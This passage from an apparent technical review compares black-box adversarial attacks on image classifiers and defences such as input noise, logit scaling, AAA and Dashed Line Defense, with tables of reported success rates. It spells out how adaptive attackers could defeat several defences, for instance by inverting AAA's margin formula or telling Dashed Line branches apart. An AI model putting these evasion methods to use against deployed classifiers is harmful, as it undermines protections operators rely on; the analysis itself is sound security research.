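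HopSkipJump did much worse in the same test, succeeding on 13% to 30% of the photographs. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' results on the same type of classifier. After 5,000 queries, the median of their largest changes was 0.017, so well over half of their photographs would have met the limit of 0.05. Perhaps Wang and colleagues ran the version of HopSkipJump that minimises the overall change, which would put it at a disadvantage in a test that limits the largest change.

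Other attacks rely on the shape of the boundary. SurFree, from 2021, uses its queries to try moves in many directions instead of estimating the gradient, and it chooses those moves by assuming that the boundary is nearly flat at close range. This helps mainly when the attacker is limited to between a few hundred and a thousand queries. The Triangle Attack draws a triangle through the original image and two successive adversarial examples, and adjusts the triangle's angles to find adversarial examples closer to the original.

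Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, adapted an evolutionary algorithm that normally ranks candidate images by their scores. With labels alone, the algorithm can't rank the candidates if all of them are still classified correctly. The attack therefore starts near the original image and rapidly widens the search until one of the 23 candidates gets a wrong label. Of the attacks they compared, theirs found the smallest changes on average. It took an average of 25 seconds on ImageNet, against 75 to 301 seconds for three competitors on the same kind of hardware.

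### Scores and labels on the same models

The most direct evidence of how much scores help an attacker comes from *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which implemented 16 score-based and 13 label-only attacks in a common framework. The table uses results for a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10 from the public BlackboxBench leaderboard. It compares the attacks of each kind that had the lowest median number of queries, excluding those that use a proxy model. In the "largest change" rows, the limit applies to the change in any one pixel value, and in the "overall change" rows, it applies to the total size of the change.

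| Goal and limit | Score-based: median queries (success) | Label-only: median queries (success) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, largest change | PPBA: 16 (99.1%) | SignFlip: 120 (100%) | 7.5 |
| Any wrong label, overall change | PPBA: 122 (99.1%) | Triangle Attack: 225 (100%) | 1.8 |
| Targeted, largest change | PPBA: 267 (100%) | GeoDA: 1,223 (100%) | 4.6 |
| Targeted, overall change | PPBA: 711 (92.8%) | Triangle Attack: 2,780 (92%) | 3.9 |

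PPBA is a random search, SignFlip randomly reverses the direction of the change at some pixels, and GeoDA treats the boundary as nearly flat. Without scores, the best attacks needed about two to eight times as many queries and succeeded about as often. The best label-only attacks therefore need fewer than the thousands of queries that Dashtbani and colleagues claim, at least when any wrong label will do. Their claim is more accurate for older methods and for targeted attacks.

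The choice of method can matter more than access to scores. When the largest change was limited and any wrong label counted as success, HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,025 queries and succeeded on 91% of images. SignFlip, which also uses only labels, needed less than an eighth as many queries. It also needed fewer than NES, which uses scores and had a median of 190.

NES and HopSkipJump both estimate gradients, so comparing their query counts roughly tests the one-bit calculation. HopSkipJump needed 5.4 times as many queries as NES, compared with the theoretical 1.57. Bisection explains only part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably due to HopSkipJump having to move from a noisy starting image to one close to the original.

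The benchmark's results for hardened models suggest that score-based and label-only attacks were not tested under equal conditions. In targeted attacks with a limit on the overall change to the image, the best label-only methods succeeded on about 85% of images against one adversarially trained classifier, while no score-based method succeeded on more than 8%. Since seeing the scores can't make an attacker worse off, a gap this large probably means that the label-only attacks were allowed bigger changes. If the same was true for ordinary classifiers, the table understates how much the scores helped.

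Even so, the separate tests by Wang and colleagues support the main result, because success rates were still near 100% with an explicit limit and full-sized photographs.

### An attack on Google Cloud Vision

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019), in *Guessing Smart*, showed that this kind of attack could also work on a commercial service. They replaced the Boundary Attack's uniform random changes with better guesses, biased towards smooth, low-frequency patterns, the regions where the current image and the original differ most, and the gradient of a proxy model. The attacker still uses the label to decide whether to keep a change, so a bad guess only wastes a query.

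Brunner and colleagues used this approach to craft convincing adversarial images for Google Cloud Vision with a few hundred queries. The score-based attack by Ilyas and colleagues on the same service took about 20,000 queries, but the two attacks had different aims and limits, so this comparison doesn't show that labels are better than scores. Brunner and colleagues presented their attack as a demonstration and did not measure a success rate over many images. The demonstration does show that withholding the scores would not have protected this service from an attacker with a few hundred queries and some prior knowledge of images.

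### Where label-only attacks remain weak

Withholding scores makes the most difference when the attacker can make very few queries. In the benchmark's easiest setting, the score-based attack PPBA succeeded on half of the images within 16 queries, whereas the label-only attack SignFlip needed 120. With a limit of 100 queries per image, most score-based attacks of this kind would succeed and most label-only ones would fail. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) presents a method for limits of 100 and 250 queries. The method succeeds about five times as often as the label-only attacks it is compared with, but it uses a proxy model to guide the search.

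Targeted attacks are harder too. With 20,000 queries on ImageNet, targeted HopSkipJump still had to change some pixel value by 0.091 in the median case, about three times the common limit of 8/255. The version that accepts any wrong label needed a change of only 0.007. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the targeted attack starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class, and the search may get stuck at a boundary point that is closer to the original than its neighbours but still far away. Zheng and colleagues had to raise the budget for targeted attacks on ImageNet, both score-based and label-only, from 10,000 to 100,000 queries, because most methods would not have produced a single adversarial example with the smaller budget.

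Tight limits require more queries because a label-only attack uses most of its queries to shrink a change that already works. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's largest change to any pixel value had a median of 0.057 across ImageNet photographs, so it would have failed on most of them under a limit of 8/255, or 0.031. With 5,000 queries, the median was 0.017, well within that limit. Score-based attacks also often fail when the limit is very strict. At 1/255, the best one Zheng and colleagues tested succeeded on only 31% of ImageNet photographs.

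Some photographs and models resist both kinds of attack. Zheng and colleagues found that no method succeeded on certain images, or succeeded only after a very large number of queries, and that these images tended to be far from the decision boundary. Newer architectures such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers also took more queries per success than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. But in tests by Wang and colleagues, the best label-only attack still fooled a vision transformer on 99.7% of photographs, with a median of 188 queries.

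## Does adding random noise to the answers stop the search?

Random noise stops many attacks that were built for exact answers, but it is much less effective against an attacker who expects it. Unlike a rounded score, a score with fresh noise changes each time the attacker sends the same image, so they can average the answers to recover the underlying score. The number of queries they need depends on how large the noise is compared with the change they are trying to measure.

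### Where the noise goes, and who notices

The operator can add a random number to each score after the model has classified the image. If the service picks the label from the noisy scores, the noise may change the label. For the cat photograph, with a margin of 0.32 and noise of standard deviation 0.05, that would happen about once in 400,000 queries. With a margin of 0.05, about one answer in four would be wrong. The operator can avoid this by choosing the label before adding the noise.

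A defender can also add noise to the image before the model classifies it. The model then scores a slightly different image each time, so both the scores and the label can change, and honest users get somewhat less accurate answers.

A third option is to multiply all the logits by one random positive number. This changes the confidence that users see but never the label, because the largest logit stays the largest. The cat's score of 0.64 becomes 0.51 if the multiplier is 0.5, and 0.80 if it is 2.

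### Averaging the noise away

Suppose each returned score contains independent noise with standard deviation σ, and an attacker wants to know which of two images has the lower true score. They query each image *n* times and compare the averages. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). If the true scores differ by Δ, and the attacker wants this difference to equal *z* standard errors, the number of pairs of queries is:

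*n* = 2*z*²σ²/Δ²

At *z* = 2, the attacker gets the right answer about 98% of the time. If σ = 0.05, this takes 200 pairs when the difference is 0.01, but only 8 pairs when it is 0.05.

Longer probes need far fewer pairs because Δ is squared. If the score has a slope of 0.4, a probe of 0.001 changes it by 0.0004, and detecting that change takes 125,000 pairs. A probe of 0.05 changes it by 0.02, which takes 50 pairs. Curvature limits how long the probe can be, as it does with rounded scores.

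This technique is called expectation over transformation because it averages over the random transformations that a defence applies. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that an attacker who has the model's weights averages gradients, while one who can only send queries averages the answers for each input.

Repeating queries is not always the best use of them. An attacker who estimates a gradient already averages over many random directions, and this average cancels noise too. Let *r* be the noise in one measured difference divided by the typical size of the true difference, so that *r*² = 2σ²/Δ². If the attacker spends *B* pairs of queries in *d* dimensions and measures each direction *n* times, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly:

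cosine ≈ √(*B* / (*d*(*n* + *r*²)))

This is highest when *n* is 1, so the attacker should always try a new direction instead of repeating an old one. With σ = 0.05 and a typical difference of 0.02, *r*² is 12.5. Trying a new direction each time then takes 13.5 times as many queries as an attack without noise, and measuring each direction ten times takes 22.5 times as many.

In random search, the attacker accepts or rejects each change separately, so favorable noise can make a useless change look good. If the attacker's program stores that score as the one to beat, later improvements may fail to beat it and the search stalls. The attacker can reduce this problem by repeating queries.

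An operator could make repetition useless by calculating the noise from the image, so that the same image always gets the same noise. But the attacker can still get new noise by changing a single pixel value by one level out of 256, which hardly affects the true score. A colour photograph of the usual size has about 300,000 such near copies. If the operator gives near copies the same noise, the noise cancels out when the attacker compares them.

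### Noise on the scores

In 2021, Aithal and Li tested adding independent normal noise to every score, mostly against targeted attacks. On ImageNet, with a limit of one million queries, the NES attack succeeded on all images when the scores had no noise, on 20% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001, and on 2% when it was 0.01. Noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected accuracy. In the score-based tests, they also restored the original top label whenever the noise had changed it.

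They calculate that noise of 0.01 should multiply the number of queries on their CIFAR-10 model by about 5,000. The averaging formula gives the same figure with *z* = 1 and a score change of 0.0002, the average they measured for a short probe.

Averaging repeated queries helped surprisingly little in these tests. With noise of 0.01, AutoZOOM's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 20% with single queries to only 30% with 1,000 repeats. With noise of 0.0001, it rose from 42% to 54%. By the formula, two pairs of queries are enough to detect the average change of 0.0002 at that lower noise level, but the median change was only 0.00000003, which would take about 90 million pairs. The changes are this small because a targeted attack that starts from the original photograph has to follow the target class's score while it is almost zero, and short probes barely move it. The experiment therefore shows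 that repetition can't make up for a badly chosen probe, but it doesn't test a longer probe or a start from an image of the target class.

Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise only when the highest score is below a threshold. Most ordinary photographs get a high score, whereas an attacker has to pass close to the decision boundary, where scores are often lower, so the noise can be much heavier than if it were added to every answer. With a threshold of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, ImageNet models lost between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The loss affects users whose photographs are hard to classify. When noise is added to all 1,000 class scores, the largest addition is typically about 0.32, so a photograph whose top score is below 0.3 will usually get an arbitrary label.

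Against targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs, these settings reduced the success rate of NES from 100% to 8% and that of HopSkipJump from 100% to zero. The defence was weaker when the attacker would accept any wrong label. SimBA still succeeded on 96% of photographs and Square Attack on 38%. This may be because the service adds no noise if the cat photograph reaches the boundary with scores of 0.48 for cat and 0.48 for fox, since both are above the threshold of 0.3. Raising the threshold to 0.4 stopped SimBA completely, but Square Attack still succeeded on 30% of photographs. A threshold of 0.6 reduced that to 15% but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

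Aithal and Li also allowed attackers up to ten billion queries and varied their step sizes, with little effect, but did not try averaging. HopSkipJump's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 3% with 10,000 queries and zero with ten billion, which suggests that the attack had stopped making progress rather than run out of queries. When Dashtbani and colleagues tested their own implementation of the defence on ImageNet, Square Attack succeeded on 88% of photographs within 10,000 queries.

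### Noise on the input

Byun and colleagues' Small Noise Defense adds normally distributed noise to every pixel value before classification. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 75.5%. It lowered the average success rate of six attacks, three of them label-only, from 88% to 10% when attacks were limited to 20,000 queries.

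Such faint noise has a large effect on label-only attacks because the attackers send images close to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues found that the noise changed the label of about 25% of those images, but only 2% of ordinary test images. They also found that it made the margin vary with a standard deviation of 0.04, so by the averaging formula, an attacker would need 128 pairs of queries to detect a change of 0.01.

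Another argument against averaging is that the average score of many noisy copies differs from the score of the clean image. For example, if a function adds up the squares of 150,528 inputs, noise of 0.01 makes the average too high by about 15. This error is the same for every image, so it disappears when the attacker compares two images. In a real network the error does vary between images, but the attacker has to fool the noisy service, not the clean model behind it. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the averaged function as the attacker's real objective.

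Qin and colleagues give a theory of when the same defence works. If ν is the size of the defender's noise and μ the length of the attacker's probe, their upper bound on the number of queries is proportional to (ν/μ + 0.71)². Noise the same size as the probe raises the bound about 6-fold, and noise ten times the size of the probe raises it about 230-fold. An attacker who knows about the noise should therefore lengthen the probe.

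The measurements agree. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, report failure rates, which convert to the following success rates for NES on an ImageNet classifier:

| Noise added to the input | Probe of 0.001 | Probe of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 29% | 82% |
| 0.02 | 24% | 69% |

Making the probe ten times longer recovered most of the success rate lost to the noise, without repeating queries. But the probe can be too long, and one of 0.05 reduced the success rate to 77% even without noise. Averaging 15 answers per query, with a probe of 0.01 and a budget 15 times as large, raised the success rate against the stronger noise from 69% to 78%.

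Qin and colleagues also tested averaging with the total budget fixed at 10,000 queries and noise of 0.02. The table shows success rates with 1, 5 and 10 repeats of each query.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: 1, 5, 10 repeats | ImageNet: 1, 5, 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 52%, 55%, 56% | 24%, 23%, 22% |
| Bandit | 30%, 42%, 46% | 40%, 48%, 51% |
| SignHunter | 63%, 78%, 81% | 47%, 54%, 57% |
| Square Attack | 70%, 84%, 88% | 65%, 80%, 83% |

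Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging over repeated queries has a limited effect. That is fair for NES, which estimates gradients and so gains little from repetition, but hard to accept for Square Attack, which succeeded on more than 80% of images without any extra queries in total. When they tuned the attacks' settings against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Square Attack succeeded on 90% of photographs. Its successful attacks took an average of 82 queries, compared with 77 without noise. The defence reduced accuracy by 1.9 points.

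Noise was more useful on a model that was already hard to fool. On an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 84% to 61%. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 61.6% to 58.2%, compared with 74.9% for the ordinary model.

### Random scaling of the logits

Dashtbani and colleagues designed Random Logit Scaling to avoid any loss of accuracy. For each query, the service multiplies all the logits by a new random number. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 60% when that number was drawn from between 0.5 and 10, and to 43% when it was drawn from between 0.5 and 1,000.

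In the next test, the attacker could average the answers. The test used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and allowed 1,000 steps for each, with 1, 5 or 10 queries per step.

| Defence | 1 query | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise of 0.01 | 57% | 77% | 83% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 57% | 67% | 74% |
| Noise on the logits | 57% | 66% | 70% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40% | 51% | 55% |
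| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36% | 41% | 43% |

Scaling withstood averaging better than the other defences, but an attacker has a better method than averaging. All the logits in one answer share the same multiplier, so it cancels out when the attacker divides one difference between logits by another. In the cat example, cat leads fox by 0.7 and dog by 2.8, which gives a ratio of 0.25 whatever the multiplier. After the small trial change from the first section, the ratio is 0.67/2.79, or 0.24. The attacker can therefore see the progress with a single query to each image. This requires at least three logits, or three scores with enough digits to calculate the differences. The service in Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model returns the scaled logits themselves, which would give the attacker what they need.

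Using the wide range is also almost the same as returning only the label. About 99% of the multipliers are above 10, and for the cat photograph any multiplier above 10 gives a score of more than 0.999. The scores therefore lose most of their meaning for users who rely on confidence. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and state that the defence doesn't work against label-only attacks, because it leaves the label unchanged. Square Attack's 43% success rate therefore doesn't show that the other 57% of images are safe, since an attacker could switch to one of the best label-only attacks, which rarely fail on ordinary classifiers.

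### Noise that changes the label

Noise hinders label-only attacks only if it changes some labels. Attacks that use short probes are very sensitive to it. On a full-sized photograph, one of HopSkipJump's probes may move the image towards or away from the boundary by only about a millionth. Input noise of 0.01 moves it by about 0.01, so the label depends almost entirely on the noise. Bisection also fails, because a single wrong label sends the search into the wrong half, and the search never returns to the other half.

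In their supplement, Qin and colleagues apply the same theory to label-only attacks and report how those attacks performed with a budget of 10,000 queries. None of the attacks repeated its queries to cancel the noise.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: no noise | CIFAR-10: noise of 0.02 | ImageNet: no noise | ImageNet: noise of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 99.8% | 38% | 85% | 12% |
| SignFlip | 100% | 46% | 90% | 14% |
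| RayS | 100% | 79% | 93% | 67% |

RayS probably withstood the noise best because it compares large changes to the image instead of estimating a gradient from tiny ones. Sign-OPT estimates how the distance to the boundary changes with direction. When Qin and colleagues made its probes ten times longer, its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose only from 6.5% to 7.9%.

Byun and colleagues adapted HopSkipJump to the noise by sending each query several times and taking the most common label. On CIFAR-10 with input noise of 0.01, the ordinary attack succeeded on 23% of images with 10,000 queries and on 31% with 200,000. Repeating every query 20 times within the larger budget raised success to 47%, but with only 10,000 queries, repetition made the attack worse. Overcoming input noise by simple voting therefore takes many queries, though this method spends as many on easy decisions as on close ones.

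PopSkipJump, which Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause published in 2021, is a version of HopSkipJump built for random labels. It replaces ordinary bisection with a search that allows for wrong answers, and it adjusts the number of queries to the amount of noise, so that each step is about as accurate as it would be without noise. As the noise decreases, the number of queries falls to HopSkipJump's. In the paper's tests, several randomised defences offered almost no extra robustness against label-only attacks. This is the strongest evidence that the low success rates in the table come from attacks that weren't designed for noise. The attacker still needs the extra queries, and may need a few more to confirm that the finished image works reliably.

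*PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a second neural network to try to recognise queries that an attacker sends to estimate a gradient, and randomises only the answers to those queries. For each one, there is a 50% chance that the service reverses whether the answer indicates a successful attack. Guo and colleagues report that this protects against four label-only attacks, including HopSkipJump and SignFlip, even with 50,000 queries, and that it remains effective against attackers who know how it works.

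If the service reversed only 40% of the answers, the remaining bias towards the truth would let an attacker recover the gradient with about 25 times as many probes as with no reversals. At exactly 50%, the answers contain no information, so averaging them is useless. The protection then depends entirely on the detector. An attacker gets true answers to any probes the detector misses, and honest users get unreliable answers if it wrongly flags their photographs. Guo and colleagues accept that the detector therefore has to be very accurate.

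### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also adds noise to the input, but it returns the most common label over many noisy copies, and its protection doesn't depend on what the attacker can find out. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this label can't change if the overall change to the image is smaller than a certain radius. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the label has probability *p* under that noise, the radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

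For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. Spread evenly over the cat photograph, a change of that size alters each input number by about 0.0015, so the guarantee covers only small changes. Within the radius, it holds even against an attacker who has the weights and unlimited queries, because no adversarial example exists there. Byun and colleagues note that certified defences of this kind use noise of at least 0.25, compared with 0.01 in their own. The majority vote removes most of the randomness from the answers, and Qin and colleagues note that this can help an attacker estimate gradients more accurately.

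## Do deliberately misleading scores hold up better?

Misleading scores can stop an attacker who trusts them. One published defence of this kind has already failed against attackers who adapted to it, and no one has yet made a good attempt to break two newer ones. The operator keeps the label the same but changes the scores by a fixed rule, rather than adding noise, so that an attacker who gets closer to the decision boundary often sees the margin grow. Repeating a query returns the same misleading scores, so averaging doesn't help.

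### Reversing the margin

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, introduced a defence known as AAA. It works on the margin in logits, which is the highest logit minus the second highest. The operator divides the possible margins into bands, 6 wide by default, and reverses the order within each band. If *m* is the true margin and *c* is the centre of its band, the linear version aims to display:

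displayed margin = 2*c* − *m*

Suppose a photograph has a true margin of 11. Its band runs from 6 to 12, centred on 9, so the service displays 7. A change that lowers the true margin to 10 raises the displayed margin to 8, and the attacker rejects it. A change that raises the true margin to 11.5 lowers the displayed margin to 6.5, and the attacker keeps it. The search therefore moves away from the decision boundary and gets stuck just below 12. To escape, the attacker needs a single change that brings the true margin below 6, into the next band.

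The sine version bends the margin more smoothly. With τ as the width of a band, it aims for:

displayed margin = *m* − 0.7τ sin(2π(*m* − *c*)/τ)

| True margin | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed, linear | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Displayed, sine | 7.4 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

As the true margin falls through a band, the sine version's displayed margin falls, then rises, then falls again. The curve has no sudden jumps that might alert an attacker.

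Once the service has chosen a margin to display, it adjusts the logits in 100 small steps to produce that margin and to keep the top confidence score close to a separately calibrated value. This process added about 14% to the time per image in Chen, Huang and colleagues' timing test.

AAA preserved much of the classifiers' accuracy against ordinary attacks. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, 2,500 queries of Square Attack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 0.1%. Accuracy under the same attack was 80.6% with the linear version of AAA and 67.4% for an adversarially trained model. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 9.3% without a defense and 62.5% with AAA.

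AAA also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On CIFAR-10, the average mismatch fell from 3.5% to 2.5%, but that average can hide large errors on difficult photographs. If two classes are almost tied, with a true margin of 0.1, the linear version is designed to display a margin of 5.9. With ten classes, a margin that large requires a top score of at least 0.976. The service must then either mislead the honest user or give the attacker a more accurate margin, and the default settings favour the first option.

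### Attackers who change direction

An attacker who suspects a reversed margin can accept changes that raise it. Chen, Huang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 100 queries per image. Accuracy with the linear version of the defence fell from 81.4% to 57.3%, but with the sine version it fell only from 78.3% to 76.4%. A search in both directions did no better against the sine version. They argued that real attackers wouldn't know about the defence and would need queries and effort to work it out.

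The sine version has a weakness that this short test did not reveal. At any point on the curve, the displayed margin either rises or falls as the true margin falls, so it can mislead an attacker who tries to lower it or one who tries to raise it, but not both. Fu and colleagues' attacker therefore lowers the displayed margin until 23 attempts in a row bring no improvement, then raises it until progress stops again, and so on.

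In the example above, an attacker who lowers the displayed margin reaches its low of 6.2 at a true margin of about 10.3. The attacker then accepts only changes that raise the displayed margin. The displayed margin can rise to 11.8 while the true margin falls to 7.7, and switching back to decreases takes the search into the next band. Because the displayed margin rises on both sides of a low point, some attempts move the true margin back towards 12 instead. These attempts waste queries, but the attacker can try again.

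Fu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the models classified correctly, with a limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. On the RegNet-Y classifier, accuracy under Square Attack fell from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear version of AAA, and from 61.7% to 41.5% with the sine version.

Reversing the formula is a better attack on the linear version than changing direction. An attacker who knows the width of the bands can do this because the displayed margin stays in the same band as the true one. For example, a displayed margin of 7 means a true margin of 18 − 7, or 11. The attacker gets the true margin from a single query, apart from small errors left by the adjustment of the logits.

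Dashtbani and colleagues built a similar alternating attack, called Pendulum, and allowed it up to 10,000 queries. They ran it against the sine version on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a limit of 0.05.

| Attack on AAA-sine | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Square Attack | 45.8% | 115 |
| Pendulum, switching after 5 failures | 74.9% | 2,370 |
| Pendulum, switching after 10 failures | 81.4% | 2,946 |

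Extra queries alone barely helped the ordinary attack, which succeeded on 44.0% of images with 1,000 queries and 46.2% with 10,000. A small change to the attacker's rule cut the share of images that AAA protected from more than half to less than a fifth. A success rate that stays flat as queries increase therefore doesn't show that a defence works, because the attack may be stuck for a reason that a different attack would avoid.

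### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense, which they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, to mislead attackers in both directions. It also divides margins into bands, but it cuts each band into narrow strips and alternates between two formulas from one strip to the next. If *b* is the bottom of the band, τ its width and *h* a number between 0 and 1, the formulas are:

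upper branch = *b* + *h*τ + (1 − *h*)(*m* − *b*)

lower branch = *b* + *h*τ − *h*(*m* − *b*)

On the upper branch, the displayed margin falls as the true margin falls. On the lower branch, it rises. In the main experiments, τ is 6, *h* is 0.3 and each strip is 0.12 wide, which gives the following answers:

| True margin | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | lower | upper | lower | upper |
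| Displayed margin | 6.60 | 10.53 | 6.66 | 10.39 |

Suppose an attacker lowers the true margin from 9.9 to 9.8. The displayed margin drops from 10.53 to 6.66, so they keep the change. They then get stuck, because every smaller true margin in the same band has a displayed margin above 6.66. If they switch to raising the displayed margin, they soon reach the upper branch, where raising it moves them away from the decision boundary.

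Fu and colleagues prove a bound on how often an ordinary attack can succeed, even with unlimited queries. The proof covers a version that chooses the branch at random, with probability *p* for the upper one. If no single change moves the true margin by as much as ε, and the original margin is at least τ, then:

chance of success ≤ *p*^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With *p* = 0.5 and τ = 6, the bound is about 0.05% if ε is 0.5, but 25% if ε is 2, so it is weak for attacks that take large steps. It also doesn't cover photographs that start with a margin below 6. On RegNet-Y, ordinary Square Attack succeeded on about 23% of photographs against both the random and the fixed version.

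A second theorem covers attackers who change direction and gives a minimum for the average number of switches they need. With ε = 0.5, the minimum is five. If each switch takes 23 failed attempts, five switches take 115, a small part of a budget of 2,500 queries. The theorem therefore guarantees only a modest delay, although the actual average could be much higher.

### Testing the dashed line

The experiments compared four versions of Square Attack. Two were the ordinary and reversing versions. A third accepted half of all changes that made the displayed margin worse. The fourth used simulated annealing, accepting many such changes at first and fewer later. The table shows the accuracy of RegNet-Y after each attack.

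| Tactic | No defence | Input noise 0.01 | Input noise 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1% | 49.8% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Random acceptance | 32.4% | 56.7% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |
| Changing direction | 6.9% | 57.6% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |

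The worst result for Dashed Line Defense is 66.3%, under simulated annealing, which is better than the worst result for any other defence. Fu and colleagues incorrectly describe this as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing strategy alone. An operator facing simulated annealing would do slightly better with another defence in the table, the linear version of AAA. An attacker can also use tactics that are not in the table.

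Simulated annealing is a very weak attack. It left the undefended model with 61.5% accuracy, whereas the ordinary attack left it with 3.1%. The defence added less than five percentage points of accuracy against simulated annealing, which was supposedly its hardest test, and about three points on the other two models. In tests that limited the overall change to the image, the defended and undefended versions differed by at most 1.1 points, and on one model the undefended version did very slightly better.

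The attack is weak because of its settings. At the starting temperature of 25, the attacker has an 82% chance of accepting a change that raises the displayed margin by 5. After 500 steps without a reset, they still accept a change that raises it by 1 about 84% of the time. For much of the attack, they move at random and hardly use the scores, so misleading scores have little effect. The 66.3% therefore doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who used the scores well.

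Such an attacker could probably undo the defence. With *h* = 0.3, the attacker can tell which branch an answer comes from, although Fu and colleagues argue otherwise. The lower branch only produces values in the bottom 30% of a band, and the upper branch only produces values above that. A displayed margin of 6.66 is in the bottom 30% of the band from 6 to 12, so it must come from the lower branch, and the true margin is 6 + (1.8 − 0.66)/0.3, or 9.8.

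An attacker who doesn't know the settings can compare the two branches. For the same true margin *m*, the upper value minus the lower value is exactly *m* − *b*, where *b* is the bottom of the margin's band. The attacker makes tiny changes to the image until both branches have produced answers, then uses the gap between them to measure progress. In the example, the gap between 10.53 and 6.66 is 3.87, and the true margins are 3.9 and 3.8 above the bottom of the band. Fu and colleagues tested neither of these methods.

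They did recognise a related problem with the random version, where repeating a query eventually reveals both branches. They estimate that this takes five queries on average when the branches are equally likely, but the correct figure is three. They recommend the fixed version to avoid this problem, but its strips are so narrow that an attacker can do nearly the same thing by querying slightly different images. Their implementation also changes only the top class's score, so an attacker can still see the true scores of all the other classes and track the runner-up's score as it rises.

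### Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and Dashed Line Defense need only the model's scores. Gradient Confusion Defense, which Javeri and colleagues published in October 2026, also uses the model's weights. For each query, the service calculates the true gradient of the margin and looks for scores that would make the gradient appear to point in the opposite direction.

To do this, it uses the Jacobian, *J*, a table of slopes that shows how each logit responds to each input number. If *g* lists the slopes of the true margin with respect to the logits, the target is:

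target direction = −*J*ᵀ*Jg*

Here *Jg* is the direction in which changing the image raises the true margin fastest. Multiplying by *J*ᵀ gives the effect of that change on each logit, and the minus sign reverses that effect. An optimiser then searches for scores whose margin has slopes close to this target.

A distortion budget limits the search to score changes whose absolute values add up to at most 0.5, enough to move 0.25 from one class to another. For ImageNet, the optimiser changes only 20 of the 1,000 scores to save time. The service then rescales the scores to add up to 1 and restores the original top label if it has changed.

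Javeri and colleagues report that all this adds about 15% to the time needed to answer a query. That seems low, because calculating even one gradient usually takes about as long as classifying the image, if not longer. Operators should measure the added time on their own systems.

The main tests allowed 1,000 queries per image. The table shows attack success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. "Largest" and "overall" again mean limits on the largest change and the overall change, and "few pixels" means a limit on the number of altered pixels.

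| Defence | Bandit, overall | Bandit, largest | Square, overall | Square, largest | SignHunter, largest | BruSLe, few pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 98.0% | 87.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 79.8% |
| Input noise | 11.6% | 41.5% | 24.9% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 82.9% |
| Noise on the logits | 12.5% | 47.7% | 21.0% | 64.1% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 4.2% | 25.1% | 12.8% | 47.3% | 21.1% | 51.8% |
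| AAA-sine | 3.3% | 38.1% | 9.8% | 43.4% | 32.1% | 66.8% |
| Gradient Confusion | 0.9% | 28.1% | 4.2% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 38.6% |

Gradient Confusion Defense had the best result in five of the six columns. With a limit on the largest change, it reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.38% to 30.71%. The successful attacks took an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 without a defence. Most successes therefore probably came from the first few large changes, before the search stalled.

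Gradient Confusion Defense compared less well with other defences on ImageNet. On a vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of photographs with this defence and 26.7% with AAA. SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the slopes, succeeded on 21.4% and 15.1% respectively.

### How confused is the gradient?

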